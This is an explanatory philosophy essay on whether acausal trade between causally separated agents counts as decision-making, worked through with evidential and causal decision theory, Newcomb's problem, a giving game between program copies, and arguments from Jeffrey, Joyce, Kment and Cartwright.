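# Whether acausal trade can count as decision-making without causality and conditional probability

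## Acausal trade and the objection that it involves no decision

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who have no causal contact with each other. Neither agent can message, observe, reward or punish the other. Each still gives up something to benefit the other, because it expects the other to do the same. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Much of the discussion has taken place on internet forums.

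A common objection is that nobody in acausal trade decides anything. On this view, an agent can decide only if it knows what its options would bring about, or at least what each would make likely, and two agents with no contact have no such knowledge about each other. If each does something that suits the other, that is a coincidence rather than a bargain. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what deciding requires. Decision theorists disagree about that, most sharply in cases very like acausal trade.

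The forum post *“Fully” acausal trade* describes two agents who reach a deal although they cannot interact causally and, in some versions, neither is sure that the other exists. Its example is a game against a copy of oneself, who is either in the next room or in another universe. A commenter argued that the next-room case is mostly not acausal, because the copies will interact after they choose and thoughts of those later dealings dominate the choice. The post reserves the word "fully" for copies in different universes, who cannot interact afterwards, and the objection is strongest against that case. The forum series *Acausal trade* starts with a similarly simple model, in which agents in separate rooms never meet, each exists only with some probability, and each can give up some of its own utility to raise another's.

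Partners like these are of interest partly because there may be a great many of them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) starts from the idea that, among a vast number of universes, some probably contain agents so similar to humans that humans' choices are evidence about theirs. These agents may also want different things from humans, so both could gain from trade. This proposal is usually called ECL, short for evidential cooperation in large worlds.

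Acausal trade differs from ordinary trade because neither party's action causes the other's, not because the outcome is more uncertain. Someone who posts a cheque to a stranger for a second-hand camera may be unable to check that the stranger is honest, and may put the chance of receiving the camera at one half. But the cheque reaches the seller, and if the seller sends the camera, the cheque is part of the reason. An acausal trade can be much less uncertain. A player facing an exact copy of herself can be nearly sure what the copy will do, but her paying does not cause the copy to pay.

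A participant in the forum discussion *Counterfactual trade* distinguished causal from acausal trade in much the same way. In causal trade, he wrote, "each transfer is conditional on the other transfer", either because the parties barter on the spot or because each will stop cooperating if the other fails to reciprocate. In acausal trade, an agent helps others who reason as it does because it believes that doing so will benefit it when other such agents help it, and there is "no specific causal chain connecting two individual transfers".

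### Two theories of choice and two test cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. To evaluate an act properly, he should multiply the utility of doing the act in each relevant state of the world (passing, failing) by the probability of that state *if he does the act*, and add up the products. The sum is the act's expected utility, and the standard advice is to choose an act that maximizes it.

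Much now depends on how to read the "if". Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act conditional on which the expected outcome is best. It reads the "if" as a conditional probability, written P(S | A) and defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero. An act A then has the value

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

where the sum runs over the states S, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S holds.

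Conditional probabilities track evidence, and evidence can run where causes do not. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome, and its defenders want a probability that ignores evidence of the coin-toss kind. One way of getting it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, is to use the probability of a conditional statement:

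U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A, S)

Here A > S means "if the agent were to do A, then S would obtain". When the agent has no influence over S, P(A > S) equals P(S) for every act A. Other versions of CDT build the causal information into the states instead, but they give the same results as Stalnaker's version in the cases that follow.

The two formulas agree for the student, since studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. They differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969 and named after the physicist who thought of it. An agent faces a transparent box holding a thousand dollars and an opaque box holding either a million dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. She knows all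 of this.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars by the evidential formula, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Accuracy makes no difference under the causal formula, because the money is already in place. If r is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth 1,000,000r and two boxes are worth 1,000,000r + 1,000, so an agent who follows CDT takes both.

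One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem is set up to reward irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who finds a million would have had a thousand more by taking both boxes. They can also grant that it would be wise to become someone who takes one box, given the chance before the prediction, and still insist that taking one box is the wrong act once the prediction has been made.

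The other test case, a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, is closer to trade. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, yet each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Psychological twins think alike and know it, so one twin's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other cooperates, but it does not cause the other to cooperate. Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis noticed that this gives each twin a Newcomb problem, with the other twin's act in the role of the opaque box. A twin who follows EDT cooperates, while one who follows CDT does not.

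The case is easier to picture with artificial agents, since two of them can run identical source code. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that EDT, some unorthodox variants of CDT, and functional decision theory all prescribe cooperation between two such programs. Adherents of functional decision theory choose by logical dependence, which holds between two acts when they are outputs of the same computation or of provably related ones.

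### The giving game

In a simple game, two separated agents each choose between giving and keeping. An agent that gives loses 1 unit, and the other agent gains 3. Each agent cares only about its own units.

| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **I give** | I get 2, the other gets 2 | I get −1, the other gets 3 |
| **I keep** | I get 3, the other gets −1 | I get 0, the other gets 0 |

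This is a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping is better by 1 in each column, and mutual giving is better for both than mutual keeping.

Let p be P(other gives | I give) and let q be P(other gives | I keep). By the evidential formula,

V(give) = 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

V(keep) = 3q

so an agent who follows EDT gives when 3p − 1 is greater than 3q, which is to say when p − q is greater than 1/3. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, giving is worth 1.4 and keeping 0.9, and the agent gives. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, giving is worth 0.5 and keeping 1.2, and the agent keeps. The threshold of 1/3 is just the cost of the gift divided by its benefit. If the gift delivered 10 units instead of 3, a gap of a little over 0.1 would do.

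Only the gap matters between p, the probability that the partner gives given that the agent gives, and q, the probability that the partner gives given that the agent keeps. This is easy to overlook because people naturally describe acausal trade in terms of trust. Suppose an agent is very confident that its partner will give, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.9. Giving is worth 1.97 and keeping is worth 2.7, so the agent should keep, and it will most likely receive a gift anyway. Suppose instead that the partner will probably not give, but is much more likely to give when the agent does, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.02. Now giving is worth 0.2 and keeping is worth 0.06, so the agent should give, even though it will probably be the only one giving. The evidential agent responds to dependence, meaning any relation by which what one agent should expect of another varies with its own act.

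An agent who follows CDT always keeps. It cannot influence the partner's act, so it uses the same probability r of the partner giving for both options. Giving is worth 3r − 1 and keeping is worth 3r, so keeping is better by 1 whatever r is, and the agent does not need to estimate r.

It follows that nobody should give to a partner known to follow CDT, since p and q are both zero for such a partner. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) argues more generally that separated agents would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist, who will not return the favour, whereas two evidential decision makers can cooperate if each thinks it likely that they will reach the same decision. The timing of the choice also matters. The paper describes a mystical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with one another. By causal reasoning, an agent already separated from its partners should refuse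 the brand, but a common ancestor of all the agents would want every one of them to accept it. No such brand exists, but agents able to bind themselves in advance could achieve the same result, and an agent who can still influence both sides has causal reasons to arrange the deal. The dispute is about what remains for agents to decide once they are separated and nothing binds them.

### The objection in premises

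Here is the objection in a form that someone could check.

1. To decide is to compare what to expect given each option.
2. That comparison needs causal structure and conditional probabilities.
3. The partners in an acausal trade have no causal link.
4. No usable conditional probabilities connect their acts.

So neither partner faces a decision, and decision theorists should set the scenario aside.

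Premise (1) is close to common ground, because EDT and CDT are both special cases of one general formula. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* gives this formula, on which the worth of an option A is the value one expects after starting from one's probabilities P and *supposing* A, which yields new probabilities P_A. It requires only that P_A be a probability function that assigns A probability 1. EDT and CDT differ over what it is to suppose that one does something. But the general formula mentions neither causes nor conditional probabilities. These come in only with a particular account of supposing, so premise (2) needs a separate argument.

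That premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that a decision needs both causal structure and conditional probabilities (a strong reading), or that either one is enough (a weak reading).

The strong reading would help the objector, because the absence of a causal link between the partners would be enough to show that they make no decision, whatever the probabilities. But it also excludes other cases that seem to be decisions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an EDT agent's calculations need only a model of associations. This is the lowest rung of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which ranks models by whether they can answer questions about association, intervention or counterfactuals. One can watch similar agents face the same problem, record what they observed, what they did and how they fared, and estimate the conditional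 probabilities from the records. On the strong reading, someone who did all this and then picked the option with the best expected result would not have decided anything, which is hard to believe. The strong reading also excludes the causal decision theorist in the giving game, who concludes that she should keep without using any probability, conditional or otherwise, for what her partner does. One may think that her verdict or the evidential agent's is wrong, but even a wrong verdict is the outcome of a decision.

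The weak reading is much more believable, but it requires the objector to show both that the partners lack a causal link and that no usable conditional probabilities connect their acts. Everyone grants the first point, at least in the fully acausal case. The second is less clear. For two copies of one program, it looks as though p is close to 1 and q close to 0, which would seem to be all an evidential agent needs. For a stranger in another universe, whose existence is itself a guess, it is far from obvious how the agent could arrive at p and q. And if something else, such as logical dependence, can support a decision in place of causes and conditional probabilities, then even the weak reading of premise (2) is false.

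### Incoherent, underspecified, or not worth acting on

People who raise the objection on forums do not state its premises, and they tend to mix complaints that need different answers.

One complaint is that acausal trade is incoherent, because the thing it describes could not be a trade. In the *Counterfactual trade* discussion, a defender of the idea offered a homely example: someone helps a friend in trouble, knowing that the friend will never repay the help, because the friend would have done the same. A critic replied that the words about never being repaid make this "not a trade but just an altruistic act". Trade needs a quid pro quo, on this view, and help that brings no repayment is a gift. Another commenter asked whether acausal trade, like all trade, does not depend on some means of enforcement. (The critic's main quarrel was with a proposal to trade with people in merely counterfactual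 situations, whom he regarded as figments. When someone described trade as a mutual transfer that leaves both sides better off, he accepted the description so long as both sides really exist.)

In the giving game, each agent counts only its own units, so altruism plays no role. If p equals q, the critic is right that giving is just a gift, because the giver loses 1 unit and can expect no more in return than if it had kept. If p exceeds q by more than a third, the giver can expect, on its own evidence, to do better than the keeper can. A causal decision theorist will say that this is only a sign of repayment, and an evidential decision theorist will say that a sign this good is worth having. This is the same disagreement they have about Newcomb's problem. Whether the exchange is called "trade" matters little, because if everyone called it "correlated giving" instead, the agent would still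 have two options and would still have to do something. So the quid pro quo complaint alone does not show that there is no decision. To show that, the charge of incoherence has to apply to the choice itself, as it would if the philosopher Richard Jeffrey is correct that Newcomb problems are not decisions.

A milder complaint is that the stories leave too much out. A commenter on *ECL: Potential Objections and FAQ* wrote of Newcomb's problem that "it's incredibly underspecified how we know that Omega [the predictor] supposedly knows the outcome". He filled in the missing details in several ways and got different answers. If Omega runs endless simulations of the chooser, a causal decision theorist who is not perfectly selfish has reason to take one box, because this causes the next copy to get more money. If Omega is a human psychologist with a good track record, his best method is probably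 to guess that everybody takes one box, so the chooser should take both.

The commenter was not writing about trade, but his point also applies to it. The payoff table of the giving game does not fix p or q, so an EDT agent who has only the table cannot calculate the expected value of each option, though a CDT agent can. A description of what sort of partner the other agent is, and how the two come to resemble each other, provides some of the missing information. The commenter rejected one version of his own examples, in which Omega simulates the chooser countless times and is never wrong, because he thought that it would take magic and that no decision theory could be meaningfully applied to it. In the other versions, he said what the chooser ought to do. His complaint, if it is sound, is mostly that one name covers many decisions, which is different from claiming that there are none.

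The remaining complaint is that acausal trade is not worth acting on. The post that opened the *Counterfactual trade* discussion concedes much of this. It says that trading partners must be able to predict each other's existence and likely behaviour, and that this seems "really hard in general". Others distrust the theory more than the predictions. In the thread *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, a participant would not trust any claim about what all the plausible decision theories imply, because "humans just aren't that good at fully delineating the space of plausible solutions". He added that nobody in decision theory thought updatelessness worth investigating for the field's first half century. Updatelessness is roughly the idea of following the policy that looked best before one learned one's own situation.

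These may be excellent reasons for keeping one's unit, but they are hard to reconcile with the charge of incoherence, and an objector has to choose between the two. Calling giving a poor bet means estimating what one expects from giving and from keeping, then ranking them. An agent who puts p at 0.5 and q at 0.4, compares an expected 0.5 from giving with 1.2 from keeping, and keeps the unit has done what premise (1) describes.

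## Whether the agent has anything left to decide

Premise (1) of the objection, that deciding means comparing what to expect given each option, assumes that the agent has options to compare. The payoff table of the giving game lists two, but a table can list acts that nobody is in a position to choose. Some philosophers think this is the flaw in Newcomb's problem, and much of their argument would also apply to separated traders.

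An agent faces a decision if it could settle on more than one act, does not yet know which it will settle on, and cares about something that depends on which it chooses. A man who has slipped off a ladder may care where he lands, but he is not deciding where to land. In the giving game, the choice always affects something the agent cares about, since keeping saves a unit whatever the partner does. It is less obvious that the choice is open, meaning that the agent could settle on either act and does not yet know which it will be. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* discusses accounts on which a choice appears free because the agent's evidence during deliberation does not determine what it decides. This kind of openness depends on the agent's evidence, not on indeterministic physics, so a deterministic machine could have it.

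### Jeffrey's case against Newcomb problems

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) ranked acts by the evidential formula, which made Newcomb's problem awkward for him. For a time he accepted it as a decision problem with two-boxing as the answer, but he later gave up the idea that it was a decision problem. *Decision*, a chapter he put online, gives the argument in detail, and his *Subjective Probability* (2004) takes up the same cases.

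Jeffrey assumes that deliberating agents have probabilities for their own acts, which some philosophers deny. As an agent makes up its mind, the probability of one act climbs towards 1, and other probabilities may change along with it. For Jeffrey, seeing oneself as facing a decision means expecting those other changes to come from the changes in the probabilities of one's acts. As the student from the last section becomes surer that he will study, he becomes surer that he will pass. But the probability of passing *given* that he studies stays the same, as does the probability of passing given that he does not. Jeffrey calls this constancy rigidity and uses it to test whether someone regards one thing as promoting another. This lets him describe causal judgments using probabilities alone.

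His first complaint about Newcomb problems is that they supply too much information. Suppose that a story about the giving game supplies not only p and q, the partner's probabilities of giving given that the agent gives and given that it keeps, but also s, the probability that the agent gives given that the partner gives. Then the three numbers fix how likely the agent is to give:

P(I give) / P(I keep) = (s × q) / ((1 − s) × p)

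With p = 0.8, q = 0.3 and s = 0.8, the odds of giving are 0.24 to 0.16, so the agent must already be 60% sure that it will give. If it then decides either way, at least one of the three numbers has to change. An ordinary decision problem specifies only p and q, so s can change.

The giving game, as described so far, also supplies only p and q, so this complaint does not apply to it. But traders often reason that their partner is just like them. If an agent thinks, before deliberating, that it and its partner are exactly on a par, then s equals p, the odds of giving reduce to q / (1 − p), and the complaint applies. The only exception is a perfect match, where p = 1 and q = 0, because the formula then gives zero over zero and the probability of giving can take any value.

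Jeffrey's deeper complaint is that rigidity applies to the wrong thing. He takes an example from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1959 urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, so that smoking is only a sign of danger. In Jeffrey's version, a smoker has a 90% chance of continuing if he has the bad form of the gene and a 50% chance if he has the good form. His chance of cancer is 20% with the bad form and 1% with the good one, whether or not he smokes, and he thinks it 30% likely that he has the bad form. On these figures, the probability of cancer is 9.3% given that he continues and 2.5% given that he quits. This difference looks like a strong reason to quit, but it would disappear if he found out which form he had, because his act is evidence about cancer only while he doesn't know.

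For this smoker, the probabilities of continuing and quitting given each form of the gene stay constant. Jeffrey concludes that he is less making up his mind than finding out what was settled in advance. His form of the gene commits him to odds of either 9 to 1 or 1 to 1 on continuing, and he can't choose those odds or choose to be certain of quitting.

For Newcomb's problem, Jeffrey replaces the gene with an urn of tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. The agent and the predictor each draw from it independently, and their draws decide what the agent does and what the predictor predicts. The model easily extends to two traders if the tickets say "give" and "keep" instead. If the agent starts with no idea of the proportion, so that every value is equally likely, then p is 2/3 and q is 1/3. The gap of 1/3 is exactly the threshold in the giving game, so an evidential agent is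 indifferent between giving and keeping. Now suppose the gift is worth 10 units instead of 3, so that a gap of 0.1 is enough, and the agent begins to lean towards giving. It takes this leaning as evidence that the urn holds mostly "give" tickets.

| Agent's probability that it will give | p | q | Value of giving | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
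| 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The surer the agent is that it will give, the less it would learn about its partner from giving, because it has already inferred most of what it could. The advantage of giving disappears when the agent is about 89% sure that it will give. The advantage also shrinks in the same way if the agent leans towards keeping.

The argument does not require a predictor who moves first, and Jeffrey applies it himself to two prisoners, Alma and Boris, who think alike and cannot influence each other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued that such prisoners should cooperate, because the same reasoning will lead both to the same conclusion. He compared them to bright children working separately on the same sum. Jeffrey replies that the probability of Boris's act given Alma's changes as Alma makes up her mind. He does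 not infer that she should act as a causal decision theorist would. He thinks her problem is ignorance of what is moving her, not indecision about what to do. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's endlessly rising staircase, which looks fine at each step but cannot exist as a whole.

This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A smoker who has failed to quit five times may well believe that quitting is not among his options. But Jeffrey admits that in the original Newcomb problem the agent can surely take one box or two, as she chooses. The same goes for a trader who only has to give or keep. If both acts are open to it, the table describes a decision in which the evidence for giving weakens as the agent becomes sure of itself. That weakens the case for the trade, but the agent still has to either give or keep.

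### Joyce's reply

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, disputes Jeffrey's conclusion from the standpoint of causal decision theory. On Joyce's reading, Jeffrey thinks agents in Newcomb problems have so much evidence about correlations between their acts and the state of the world that they cannot regard their choices as causes of outcomes, and so cannot see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce answers that an agent's beliefs about the acts immediately available to her are very closely tied to the immediate causes of those acts. By making up her mind, she creates new evidence about what she will do that outweighs any correlation she already knew of.

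The trader whose three numbers made it 60% sure that it would give is still free to resolve either way. If it resolves to keep, that resolution is far better evidence about its act than anything it previously knew about agents of its kind, so it can be almost certain that it will keep. The 60% was its estimate before it had resolved on anything. In Joyce's terms, deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions.

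*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects to accounts of this type, including Joyce's, because they treat a decision as a belief that the agent may justifiably form unconstrained by evidence. The paper argues that this notion of justification is flawed and would give agents the same freedom over beliefs that they plainly form in response to evidence. But Joyce's answer to Jeffrey may not need this notion. The question is open if the evidence available before the decision does not settle it, which can be true even if no one is ever entitled to believe things at will.

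The reply only partly helps traders. Joyce wants Newcomb problems to be genuine decisions because he takes them to be counterexamples to evidential decision theory. He also examines Jeffrey's earlier solution, which required that an act still look best once one supposes one has decided on it. Joyce finds Jeffrey's later doubts about this test unconvincing, but argues that the valid arguments of this type presuppose causal decision theory. If he is right, a trader does face a decision, but it should keep its unit.

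### Whether anyone can understand the set-up

Another objection is that Newcomb's problem is defective before anyone starts deliberating. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can understand its story. If the chooser has no belief about a prediction, she should obviously take both boxes, and the problem is trivial. So she must believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take in her present circumstances. But those circumstances include her belief that the predictor has predicted "how many boxes she will take", which is the phrase that needed explaining. Every expansion of the description ends with the same phrase, so the description is infinitely long. Maitzen and Wilson think the only way to stop the regress is to let the phrase mean "two boxes", which makes two-boxing trivially correct again.

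They extend the argument to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and so in effect to the giving game. Player A's payoff depends on whether player B cooperates. They say a rational player cooperates only if she believes the other will, so A's payoff depends on whether B believes that A believes that B believes, and so on without end. They exempt repeated dilemmas, in which a player can sensibly start by cooperating and then copy the opponent's moves, whatever she believes about the opponent.

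The extension assumes that an agent gives because it believes its partner will give, which is false in the giving game. An evidential agent may give while expecting its partner to keep, as it does when p = 0.4 and q = 0.02, and a causal agent keeps even when it is sure its partner will give. The chain of beliefs about beliefs therefore does not start.

Maitzen and Wilson also have a version that mentions only conditional probabilities, not prediction. A conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. They say a rational agent gives taking one box zero probability unless it accepts that a million is likely given that it takes one box. But it can accept this only if the conditional probability is defined, which requires a probability above zero for taking one box, so the requirement is circular. The argument would apply equally well to giving and keeping. It assumes,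 though, that the agent starts with a probability of zero and needs a reason to raise it, and an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do has no reason to start at zero.

Software offers a simple counterexample to the claim that the agent's situation would take an infinitely long description. Someone can write down a program, the payoff table, and an input that describes another copy of the program receiving the same input. The text is finite, and the program will run on it. A badly written program may loop forever modelling its own modelling, but others will print an answer, and then both copies have acted in that situation.

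Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks the problem is clear enough but paradoxical, like self-referential sentences in logic. On his analysis, Newcomb's problem is a disguised prisoner's dilemma against oneself. When the chooser asks what the predictor predicted, she is asking about the decision she is trying to make, and her picture of the game contains a copy of itself. Slezak concludes that the idea of a right choice is misconceived.

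Part of Slezak's case depends on a predictor who moves first. Simon Burgess had argued that one brain state, scanned in advance, causes both the prediction and the choice. Slezak objects that only the brain state at the moment of decision counts, and that this state cannot have caused an earlier prediction. He says that assuming a gap between the scanned state and the decision tacitly gives the agent a way to outwit the predictor. Two traders avoid this difficulty if they choose at the same moment or if the order of their choices is irrelevant. If they are copies of one program, the copying explains why their choices match, without any prediction.

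Traders who are copies also face this self-reference, but it doesn't create a paradox for them. "This sentence is false" is paradoxical because it can't consistently be true or false, whereas "This sentence is true" also refers to itself but can consistently be either. The copies' choices are like the second sentence, because both copies can consistently give or both can consistently keep. A paradox would arise if each copy were built to do the opposite of what the other does, but the giving game doesn't require that.

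Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the legitimacy of Newcomb's problem against Slezak and against Maitzen and Wilson. He likens it to the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers you a reward for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow and pays whether or not you drink it. He thinks both puzzles show that one can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. A trader could likewise have good reason to be disposed to give but none to give when the time comes, and it would still have to choose.

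### Two copies of one program

Jeffrey considers a special urn whose tickets are all of one kind, though the agent does not know which. Then p stays at 1 and q at 0 however much the agent leans toward either option, so the evidential case for one-boxing, or for giving, does not fade during deliberation. Jeffrey finds the assumption "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". It is hard to accept for people, but it describes a fairly ordinary situation for computers.

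Suppose both players of the giving game are copies of one deterministic program, running on separate machines with exactly the same input. They start in the same state, and each next state depends only on the present state and the input, so the machines match at every step until both print the same answer, "give" or "keep". No signal passes between them, yet no consistent history has one copy giving and the other keeping. This rules out two of the four cells in the payoff table, so either both copies end up with 2 units or both end up with 0.

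A copy, like a chess program picking a move, can decide even though its program and input allow only one output. Someone with a faster computer could have worked out that output the day before, but the copy has not. It represents two acts, cannot tell from its evidence which one it will print, and produces the output by comparing them.

The copy plainly settles its own act, and in one sense it settles the other copy's act as well, since whatever it prints, the other prints too. Causal decision theorists think that settling the other's act in this sense is not enough. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, explains the mistake they see with a case of two boxes whose contents are always equal. If a predictor foresaw that the agent would take the left box, both contain 100 dollars, and if it foresaw the right box, both contain 10. The agent is certain that the prediction is accurate. EDT recommends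 taking the left box, even if the agent has to pay up to 90 dollars to do so. A friend who could see into the boxes would think this money wasted, since the right box holds the same amount. Gallow says the agent controls what it is rational for it to *believe* about the money and confuses this with controlling the money.

Applied to the copies, this becomes an argument for keeping. A friend who could see the other copy's choice would advise keeping whether it keeps or gives, and if it gives, keeping gains 3 instead of 2. But if the friend knows the program and has seen one copy give, he knows that the other will give as well, so he is recommending something the shared program rules out. Causal decision theorists accept this but still hold that the copy should compare its act with what would happen if it acted differently while the other copy's act stayed the same. Their opponents see no point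 in basing the choice on the outcomes 3 and −1, which cannot occur.

A copy can face a decision regardless of who is right about which act it should choose. If settling the partner's act in this thin sense counts, the copy chooses between 2 units and 0. If it does not count, the copy still settles whether it gives up 1 unit, and by causal reasoning it should not. The copying also need not be perfect. If errors make the outputs differ with probability e, whichever act the agent performs, then p is 1 − e and q is e, and an evidential agent still gives as long as e is below 1/3.

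### If every branch is already fixed

Acausal trade often involves partners in other universes or in other branches of this one. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the physical state of everything evolves deterministically, and every outcome of a so-called chance event occurs, each in a branch with a fixed weight. An objector can argue that the total value across all branches is therefore constant, so neither an agent nor its distant partners can increase it by helping each other.

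If acausal trade fails because the future is fixed, then so does ordinary trade, such as posting a cheque for a camera. The argument does not depend on the distance between the partners, their lack of contact, or even the number of branches. A single deterministic universe also has a fixed total, and in it the student could argue that he may as well not study because his grade is already settled. He would be making the same mistake as before.

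It is a mistake to infer from the total having only one value that it would be the same whatever the agent did. For the two copies, the program and the input fix the total at either 4 units or 0. The program's comparison helps fix that total, which is 4 if the comparison comes out in favour of giving and 0 if it comes out in favour of keeping.

Branching complicates matters, since an agent whose reasoning is sensitive to quantum events may give in some branches and keep in others. Its way of reasoning then affects the weight of the branches in which it gives, and an agent with a good argument for giving will give in more of them. An objector might reply that an agent should care only about its own branch. Such an agent would have nothing to gain from a partner acting elsewhere, but that would be because of what it wants, and it would be true even if nothing were determined.

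If determinism does not abolish decisions, it may still affect how to make them. Kment argues that it does in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, starting from bets devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent who is certain of determinism chooses whether to raise her arm. Either way, she bets on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together necessitate her *not* raising it. If she raises her arm, she wins 10 dollars if the proposition is true and loses 1 if it is false. If she does not, she wins 1 dollar if it is true and loses 10 if it is false.

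Given determinism, the proposition is true exactly when she leaves her arm down, so she is sure to lose a dollar if she raises it and to win one if she doesn't. But she has no influence over yesterday or the laws, so a standard version of CDT assigns the proposition the same probability, c, whichever she does. Raising her arm is then worth 11c − 1 and leaving it down is worth 11c − 10, so CDT recommends raising it. Kment agrees with Ahmed that this is wrong, because by raising her arm she would be betting that she is not making that very bet.

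The bet has the same structure as the giving game between two copies. In both, one act looks better by a constant amount (9 dollars in the bet, 1 unit in the game) whatever the facts it doesn't affect, but the comparison relies on combinations of acts and facts that cannot happen.

Kment keeps the causal idea that an agent should hold fixed the facts its decision does not affect, and adds that it should evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with those facts. From this he derives a mixture of EDT and CDT. The agent should evaluate its options as EDT does on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine its act, and as CDT does on the assumption that they don't. An option's overall value is a weighted average of these two values, with weights that depend on how strongly the agent believes that its act is determined. Kment takes no side on whether determined agents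 are free.

A copy in the giving game that is certain it is running a deterministic program should therefore give, since 2 units are better than 0. Suppose a less certain agent assigns the determined case weight w, which for simplicity is the same whether or not it gives. Giving has an evidential advantage of 3(p − q) − 1 in the determined case and a causal disadvantage of 1 otherwise, so the weighted average favours giving when w(p − q) is greater than 1/3. On this account, belief in determinism helps to justify trade, although it was supposed to make trade pointless. With a perfect match, any weight above one third is enough. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the weight has to exceed two thirds.

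Many-worlds physics is harder to accommodate, because the unaffected facts may determine only that the agent gives in some branches and keeps in others. It is not obvious which formula Kment's two assumptions imply in that case.

Kment has to reject one version of the principle that an agent should prefer an act that does better whatever the unaffected facts are, and he replaces it with a restricted version. This principle is the one behind two-boxing and keeping. Causal decision theorists have other ways to respond. Fusco (2023) defends CDT against the formal challenge in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* by stressing that laws of nature have the status of predictors. If laws are predictors, bets on them resemble Newcomb's problem, and someone who already takes both boxes in that problem has less reason to be embarrassed by such bets.

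## Whether deciding requires knowledge of causes

An agent with two open options still has to compare them, and premise (2) holds that it needs causal structure to do so. Several well-known arguments in decision theory seem to support this half of the premise by describing people who choose badly because they rely on statistics alone.

### Effective and ineffective strategies

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright once received a letter from TIAA-CREF, a company that insured college teachers. The company told her that people with a TIAA life insurance policy live longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers, but that it wouldn't be true to say she would live longer if she owned one. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) treats the effectiveness of a strategy as an objective fact: buying the policy is an ineffective way to live longer and stopping smoking is an effective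 one, whatever anybody believes or wants.

In "Causal Laws and Effective Strategies", Nancy Cartwright argues that the difference between effective and ineffective strategies depends on causal laws, such as the law that smoking causes lung cancer. Laws of association, which state how often two things occur together, cannot account for this difference. For example, people who own a certain life insurance policy tend to live longer, but buying the policy is not an effective way to lengthen one's life.

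Associations can even point the wrong way. Van't Hoff (2022), in *In defense of causal eliminativism*, imagines that 58% of people with a certain policy live to 85, compared with 76% of people without it. The policy looks dangerous until one separates people with asthma from the rest:

| Chance of living to 85 | Without asthma | With asthma |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | 90% | 50% |
| **No policy** | 85% | 40% |

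Policyholders do better in both columns. They do worse overall because four in five of them have asthma, compared with one in five of the others. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Cartwright's remedy is to hold the other causes fixed. Let K stand for a complete combination of the other causes of a goal G. A strategy S is effective for G when

Σ P(G | S and K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K)

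where the sums run over the possible combinations. The weights P(K) are the same on both sides, so the asthma that tends to accompany the policy no longer counts against it. If asthma is the only other cause and half the population holds a policy, the left side is 70% and the right side is 67%.

Her formula contains only ordinary probabilities, but choosing K takes causal knowledge. She illustrates this with graduate admissions at Berkeley, which rejected a larger share of women than of men. The difference largely disappeared when statisticians compared applicants department by department, because women tended to apply to departments that reject most people. This seems to clear the university of discrimination, since applying to a crowded department can cause rejection. Nobody would have accepted that defence if the difference had disappeared only when they grouped applicants by roller-skating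 skill.

This is a strong argument that good advice depends on causal facts, but premise (2) is about what it takes to decide. Cartwright gives burying contaminated blankets to stop malaria as one example of a useless strategy. People who buried their blankets for that reason decided to do so, even though it was a waste of time.

One can also accept Cartwright's verdicts without accepting causes. Van't Hoff defends eliminativism, the view that nothing in the world corresponds to our talk of causes. Eliminativists must give every causal claim a credence of zero, so if CDT's formula multiplied utilities by credences in causal claims, every act would have a value of zero for them and they could not choose. Van't Hoff replies that the formula needs only conditionals of the form "if I did A, then S would obtain", and that these differ from causal claims.

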